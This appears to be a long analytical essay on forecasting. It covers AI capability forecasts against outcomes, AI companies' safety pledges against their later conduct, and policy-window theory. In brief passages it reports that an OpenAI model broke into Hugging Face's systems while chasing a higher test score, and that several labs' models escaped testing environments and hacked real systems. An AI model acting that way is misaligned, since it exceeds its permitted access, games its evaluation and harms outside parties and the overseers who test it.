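In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of the resolved questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts), and one was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table gives the probability that the superforecasters and the experts each assigned to what happened.

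| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In all four cases, AI improved faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but that exaggerates the surprise because the same few generations of models produced all four results. By late 2026, AI had progressed from school contests to research problems. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions in passing an OpenAI model that solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

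The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend, much as most VIEWS entries failed to beat forecasts based on a country's recent history of violence. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend extrapolation.

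Short-range accuracy also did not help settle the long-range disagreements, because the most and least accurate forecasters held similar views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion.

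### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

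The panel has no earlier AGI date to compare these with. The question the institute repeated from 2025 was how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the people who answered both times changed their answer by at most one level.

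Its nearer forecasts began to look too low within weeks. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours a human expert would need. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

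The experts' figure is almost exactly what METR's original estimate would have given. That estimate had time horizons doubling every 7 months, which turns 1.5 hours in April into 3.4 hours in December. But *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, had already estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, which gives 7.5 hours. The experts may have expected growth to slow, and that post also expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the median forecast implied that the faster growth would stop immediately.

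### Unforeseen shocks or a discounted trend?

If AI progress surprised people because of unforeseeable shocks, forecasters should widen their ranges and otherwise forecast as before. If forecasters ignored a visible trend, they should give that trend more weight.

The trend explanation has good support for 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares that year's models with METR's 7-month doubling trend and reports that they reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early. At that rate, three months early means a task about 35% longer than predicted. That is a small miss next to the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold, although the two errors aren't measured on the same scale. Extrapolation also beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but that result covers all 38 questions, many of them on slow-moving subjects where extrapolation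 works well.

But the trend itself changed in a way nobody could have predicted from 2022 data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and are trained by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering. A forecaster in 2022 might have allowed for such a breakthrough, but couldn't have known its date or size. By the spring of 2026 the faster trend was public, so the panel's time-horizon forecast is harder to excuse.

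The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, pushed back its dates for advanced AI during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called the latest acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project's most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass human researchers before 2029, but now all the group's members thought it likely in 2027.

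Later that month OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. OpenAI's logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 models and the breaking point was itself estimated from the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes the philosopher Toby Ord's worry about a measurement artefact but doubts there is one.

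gw argues that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the steep line is a backlog clearing and should flatten out. This is plausible, but gw offered it after seeing the plot, and it is much easier to fit known facts to a jump than to predict one from them.

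A similar argument applies to Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's jump could be a delayed gain from reasoning models, and AI-driven research isn't needed to explain it. A one-time gain would leave a faster but steady trend, whereas AI that speeds up AI research would make early leads compound, as gaps do in the mathematical model when the slope is above 1.

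The available measures can't settle this yet. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of finished models' abilities, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved a great deal; a forecast based on loss alone would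 have missed that progress.

OpenAI's staff could see the break in the loss data months before the public could. For outside forecasters it was a late shock, just as a leader's secret decision to attack is a shock to a conflict model. Publishing loss curves regularly would give outside forecasters early signals of some of these shocks.

### Few answers, and chosen questions

Long-range forecasts are rarely scored. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Tetlock's 1997 question about the use of nuclear weapons over a century resolves in 2097. Many older forecasts will never resolve, either because their wording was too vague, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, or because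 nobody still measures the quantity they predicted.

AI forecasts may have the same problem much sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and the panel's time-horizon forecasts depend on METR's tests. The panel also judges its own AGI question, which resolves when more than half of its members agree that AGI exists.

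Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. In the Good Judgment Project, the average person in the sample attempted 113 of the 481 questions. Atanasov and colleagues scored people relative to others on the same question, which corrects for picking easy questions but not for picking subjects they know. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the same people would do on questions chosen for them.

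## AI companies' safety promises compared with what they did later

An AI company that promises to slow down if its models become dangerous is predicting its own behaviour, and it will also decide whether the prediction comes true. It knows its intentions better than outsiders do, but it benefits from sounding careful whatever it intends.

Analysts can still score such promises as dated forecasts. They pick a date, record what the public knew about the company then, and find the next time that keeping its promise would have meant losing money, staff or ground to competitors. The outcome is what the company did at that point. Analysts should leave out untested promises, because sincere and insincere companies behave alike until keeping a promise means giving something up.

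Spence's theory of signaling implies that what a company gives up matters more than how strongly it words its promises. The table orders the main kinds of signal by how much the company gives up, from least to most.

| Signal | Example | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | OpenAI on slowing AI development, July 2026 | Almost nothing |
| Written policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 | Some freedom, until it rewrites the policy |
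| Staff and computing power | OpenAI's pledge to its alignment team, July 2023 | A lot, but only once it hands them over |
| Outside access | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 | Some control over what the public learns |
| Revenue or time | Anthropic's delay to its next model, November 2026 | Sales and part of its lead |

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI that accompanied an open letter by AI company employees. OpenAI believed that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI. Any company could easily agree with that. Elon Musk's record shows how little such statements can predict. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month, and it was soon training such systems.

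### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Few AI companies had promised anything so specific. But OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the computing power, and no outsider could check whether the team had received it.

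Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

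OpenAI's unusual structure was another signal available in the summer of 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company, owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

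The dispute over Altman's removal is much better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about what the company would do with a dangerous model. It is weak evidence on the second question because the dispute was not plainly about safety. Anyone relying on the company's charter would have been badly wrong about what happened when the board used its authority against the wishes of staff and investors. The crisis probably also hurt the alignment team, since Sutskever was one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman.

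In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety policy setting out what the company would do if its models reached dangerous capabilities. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the levels to two, stopped tracking persuasion as a category, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival.

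The framework did affect OpenAI's conduct. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence, and turned on the safeguards the framework required at that level. This was a real but fairly mild test, because OpenAI could still launch the agent with the safeguards in place.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the longest record of changes to its safety promises. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and lists the changes that most affect pausing, safeguards and oversight.

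| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps that commitment; allows six months between full tests instead of three; loosens the rules on how to test |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its current security standard must stop |
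| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Makes promises to delay depend on what competitors do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Spells out that Anthropic may still pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust that oversees its mission request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for automated AI research; guarantees the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of all cleared staff |

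Anthropic changed the conditions for pausing in stages. The original safety-level system, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. Version 2.0 added a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The main promise remained in the policy until February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until then, still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

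Version 3.0 ended that. Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, it argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

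Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match them. It does not promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation its leaders usually describe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

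The conclusions outsiders drew at the time are also forecasts with known dates. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected the company to make some effort but do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa dismissed Anthropic's talk of a global slowdown, telling Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

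### The delay of November 2026

Five months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The passage on the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives the period as November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

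There was more than one delay, and some news reports treated them as one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei said he was willing to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

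Pausing releases costs Anthropic sales, so the expectation that it would do nothing to interfere with its business was at least partly wrong. The effect of the training delay is less clear. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race this close. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and in that model research matters much more than the start date of one training run. Lifland estimates that the two-week wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

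These estimates measure the delay's effect on the world, whereas a signal's strength depends on how much the sender gives up. But if 42 days of delay set capabilities back by two or three days, Anthropic has probably given up far less than six weeks of its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company had finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that a sham pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is a reasonable argument that the company didn't lie outright, but a weaker argument that the delay didn't just happen to fit its schedule.

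*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, too late to reduce what it received for those shares. However, it now has public shareholders who may object to the next delay.

The claim that no incident prompted the decision matters because pauses after an incident are weaker evidence. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would probably have done the same. By September Anthropic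 had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Even the November delay came amid outside pressure. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. Amodei's statement rules out a specific incident as the trigger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have delayed if those escapes hadn't happened.

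### What outside evaluators and a prospectus revealed

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access that its employees have. As it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop names SecureBio and Accenture as further embedded evaluators. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. (Amodei notes that the White House Accord of September had advocated similar steps across the industry.)

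Outside access has already produced information that Anthropic's own publications lacked. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, which can be met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed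 by then.

In its share prospectus filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

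US law makes companies liable to investors for material misstatements in a prospectus, so a false sentence there can cost far more than one in a blog post. Filings are therefore a better early signal than most corporate writing about safety, although lawyers also put remote risks in them to protect the company. Listed companies must keep filing, so these documents should become a regular source.

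### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework days before the Seoul summit and updated it before the Paris one. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. xAI issued a draft and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the finished version in August.

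Whether a company published its safety framework on time was only a modest guide to its later conduct. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the usual safety document. Google described the early release as experimental, but dozens of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. In September 2025 Google DeepMind made its framework stricter by extending it to cover harmful manipulation and some risks from using models inside the company. It also warned in the framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

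xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, while its revised framework was overdue, and published no safety document with it. Here the missed deadline pointed the right way. Meta is harder to score. Under its framework it will stop developing a system whose risk it rates as critical and cannot reduce, a promise that would be very costly to keep but that no publicly known case had tested when Meta made it. Its best-known commitment was to releasing models openly. Mark Zuckerberg argued for that at length in July 2024, then wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. He had hedged in 2024 as well, so anyone who treated the earlier essay as a firm promise was reading too much into it.

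### Scorecards

Systematic scores help because individual cases are easy to pick selectively. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman, Rishi Bommasani and a colleague scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House starting in July 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

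The companies that signed first scored highest. The seven from July 2023 averaged about 69%, the eight from that September about 45%, and Apple, which joined in 2024, scored about 13%. Signing early may indicate commitment, but the first seven were also mostly the largest AI developers, which had more to disclose and faced more public scrutiny. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose it scores zero. OpenAI ranked first a year after it had dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, a pledge that was not among the commitments the study scored.

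The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of outside experts grade companies repeatedly, so readers can check whether early grades predict later ones. The table shows the overall grades from the first three editions for the six companies included in all three.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
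| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Ranked by the scores behind their letter grades, the companies stayed in nearly the same order from December 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind and xAI narrowly overtook Zhipu, but the order was otherwise unchanged. The rank correlation is 0.89, and a random order would match at least this closely about once in 60 times. Zhipu's fall from D to F and back within a year is probably mostly noise from changes in the questions and in how the panel treated Chinese companies.

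A consistent grade may still predict little about a particular decision. Less than three months after Anthropic received the top grade for the third time, it withdrew its commitment to pause. It also later delayed a training run without pointing to an incident. The institute that gave Anthropic the top grade published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November. The grade and the publication are consistent because the institute's index ranks companies against one another, and the best of them never scored higher than a C+.

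### What pledges predicted in other industries

AI companies are too new to show whether industry pledges predict conduct, but the chemical industry has a longer history. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, the industry's US trade association created the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt codes of conduct, but the association had no outside inspectors and didn't punish members that didn't follow them.

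In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same type of business, and they improved more slowly. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. On this evidence, joining had a likelihood ratio of 1 or less, so it was no reason to think a company more likely to become cleaner.

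The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that member companies' plants had about 69% fewer than they otherwise would have. This is plausibly because an explosion immediately hurts the company and its neighbours in the industry, while slow pollution mostly hurts others. If the same applies to AI, companies may keep promises to prevent embarrassing failures, such as a model hacking a stranger's server, more reliably than promises that would slow them down.

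In a 2010 study of US industrial sites between 1993 and 2003, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep commitments to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Companies with a poor compliance history were less likely to do so. These findings support looking first at a company's past conduct and then at its latest pledge, and they suggest that promises are more reliable when someone is checking.

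All of these studies cover facilities that governments already regulated and whose emissions they measured the same way every year. AI has no equivalent of a toxic emissions register, so the studies can show that pledges without checks often fail, but not how often AI companies will break theirs.

### One update, with illustrative numbers

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that a company will accept a costly delay for safety the next time it faces the choice. The numbers here are illustrative. The analyst starts at 50%, or even odds. The company has a written policy, which is 1.5 times as likely from a company that would accept such a delay as from one that wouldn't, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The company then accepts a costly delay, which is 6 times as likely from a company that would do so again as from one that wouldn't, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

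But the next choice may be a year away, and the company could change in the meantime. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a shock that makes past behaviour irrelevant and returns the probability to 50%. The forecast is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. The next table changes one input at a time. In the row that starts at 20%, a shock returns the probability to 20% instead of 50%.

| Assumption changed | After the policy | After the delay | After allowing for shocks |
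|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| The policy carries no information (ratio 1) | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| The delay is weaker evidence (ratio 2) | 60% | 75% | 68% |
| The company has not delayed anything | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| The starting point is 20% | 27% | 69% | 54% |
| The chance of a shock is 60% | 60% | 90% | 66% |

The written policy raises the final forecast by only three points. The delay has a much larger effect, but its size depends heavily on how much the company gave up by delaying. If 60% of willing companies and 10% of unwilling ones would announce a delay like this one, the likelihood ratio is 6. If 30% of unwilling companies would do so, because it fitted their schedule or improved their image, the ratio falls to 2 and the forecast to 68%.

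The same method works for bad news. If a willing company is half as likely as an unwilling one to withdraw a promise to pause, the withdrawal has a ratio of 0.5. Adding it to the original case lowers 90% to 82% and the final forecast from 78% to 72%. Each ratio also has to account for the other evidence. If the company delayed because its policy required it to, the delay's ratio of 6 has to come from comparing willing and unwilling companies that already have such a policy.

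With a 30% chance of a shock each year and no further signals, the forecast falls from 78% after one year to 70% after two and 57% after five. A sacrifice a company makes in 2026 is therefore decent evidence about 2027 but poor evidence about 2031, unless the company has done something that would make it hard to change course.

### Erosion or influence?

One reading of the record is that safety promises erode when competition makes them harder to keep. OpenAI made its most specific pledge about computing power and did not deliver it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026 and in November, less than nine months later, declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Under the older policy, reaching the closest equivalent would have required stricter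 safeguards before it continued. The *MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest released the day before the company's share sale, accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. "Weakened" is a fair description of the change to the pause commitment, but "quietly" is not, since Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy and publishes a log of its changes.

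The other reading is that written policies shaped what companies later did, even when they fell short of the original wording. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop, so this example supports both readings. The policy created a threshold that METR could check and that the prospectus had to address. Anthropic also met a dated goal early. It had promised to build, by January 2027, a system that found weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as its paid outside testers did, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the system's completion in October 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European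 Union.

The November delay is the hardest case to classify. In the passage announcing it, Amodei refers to a higher standard for the next generation of models, not to any condition in the policy. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to give something up than that its written rules bind them. If the delay depends on the leaders' judgement, they could also decide to end it.

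January 2027 will provide some evidence. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, it will matter whether it publishes what improved and lets its embedded evaluators comment. If it extends the delay while rivals release stronger models, that would be a much stronger signal than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would be giving up more.

### Few companies, and mostly their own evidence

This record covers about five companies over little more than three years. Only a handful of their decisions tested a promise under real pressure, and these were not independent, because the companies compete with one another, hire one another's staff and react to the same incidents. So far there are too few cases for anyone to estimate a likelihood ratio of 6, which would require counting how often unwilling companies take similar steps.

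Counting only broken promises also penalises companies that make specific ones. Anthropic's retreat is easy to document because the company dates and publishes every version of its policy. A company without a written policy has nothing to retreat from, and a vague promise is hard to break. If companies learn this, they may make vaguer promises, leaving later analysts less to test.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they choose which incidents to describe, when to publish and what to leave out. The exceptions are leaks, resignations, court and securities filings, and now embedded evaluators, though even the evaluators depend on the companies for access. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models, among other things, although Anthropic had based its own judgement about the threshold partly on what it expected from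 those models.

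## Policy windows: what past openings and recent AI rules show

Governments can require AI companies to do what they have only promised to do, so anyone forecasting how these companies will behave also has to forecast policy. A proposal can stall for ten years and then become law in six weeks. Political scientists often explain such sudden changes with the idea of a policy window, a period in which a law or rule that could not have passed before can pass.

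John Kingdon introduced the idea of policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on US health care and transport policy. He started from the 1972 "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making decisions exist separately and combine unpredictably.

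Kingdon grouped these into three "streams". The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think need action, the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream contains the public mood, elections and changes in who holds office. Each develops largely on its own. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a window as an often fleeting chance to join them. A worsening statistic, such as the crime rate, or a sudden event can open a window. Someone then has to use it, usually a "policy entrepreneur" who has promoted a solution for years and now presents it as the answer to the new problem.

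Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a solution often has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention can move to another problem before anyone has worked out an answer. They add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A forecaster can therefore see early whether a proposal is ready and who might support it, but usually can't tell when a window will open.

### Long calm and sudden jumps

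Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much policy changes. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that small groups of specialists run most policy areas and keep them stable for long periods, until outsiders take an interest and policy changes abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, so they ignore most warnings until the pressure is high and then overcorrect.

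Budgets are a good test of this because governments record them every year in the same units. If spending responded smoothly to many small, independent influences, the yearly percentage changes would follow a bell curve. In 1998 Jones, Baumgartner and James True found that changes in US federal spending authority since 1947 included far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would.

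In an invented example, a budget's yearly change has a standard deviation of 3 points in 95% of years and 30 points in the other 5%. Across all years, the standard deviation is 7.3 points. The table compares this mixture with a bell curve that has the same overall standard deviation.

| Size of the yearly change, up or down | Mixture of calm and turbulent years | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.7 points | 74% | 38% |
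| 3.7 to 14.6 points | 23% | 57% |
| 14.6 to 29.3 points | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Over 29.3 points | 1.6% | 0.006% |

A forecast of little change would be right in most years, but the turbulent 5% of years account for 84% of the variance. A signal that tracks budgets well in calm years may be no help in predicting the turbulent ones.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same pattern in many Western democracies and concluded that yearly budget changes follow a power law. How extreme the changes were varied with countries' formal institutions. The power law itself is open to doubt. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that the usual test, plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, can mislead. The warning is more credible because Jones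 helped write both articles. Even if the changes don't follow a power law, huge ones are still more common than a bell curve would predict.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, institutional friction (the obstacles a decision has to overcome) increased at later stages of policymaking. A single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing one takes majorities, committee time and usually the head of government's consent. Early activity therefore follows the news fairly closely, while laws lag behind and then change abruptly. In recent US Congresses, only about 1% to 2% of bills have become law, so a surge of new AI bills shows that attention has risen but is weak evidence that any of them will pass.

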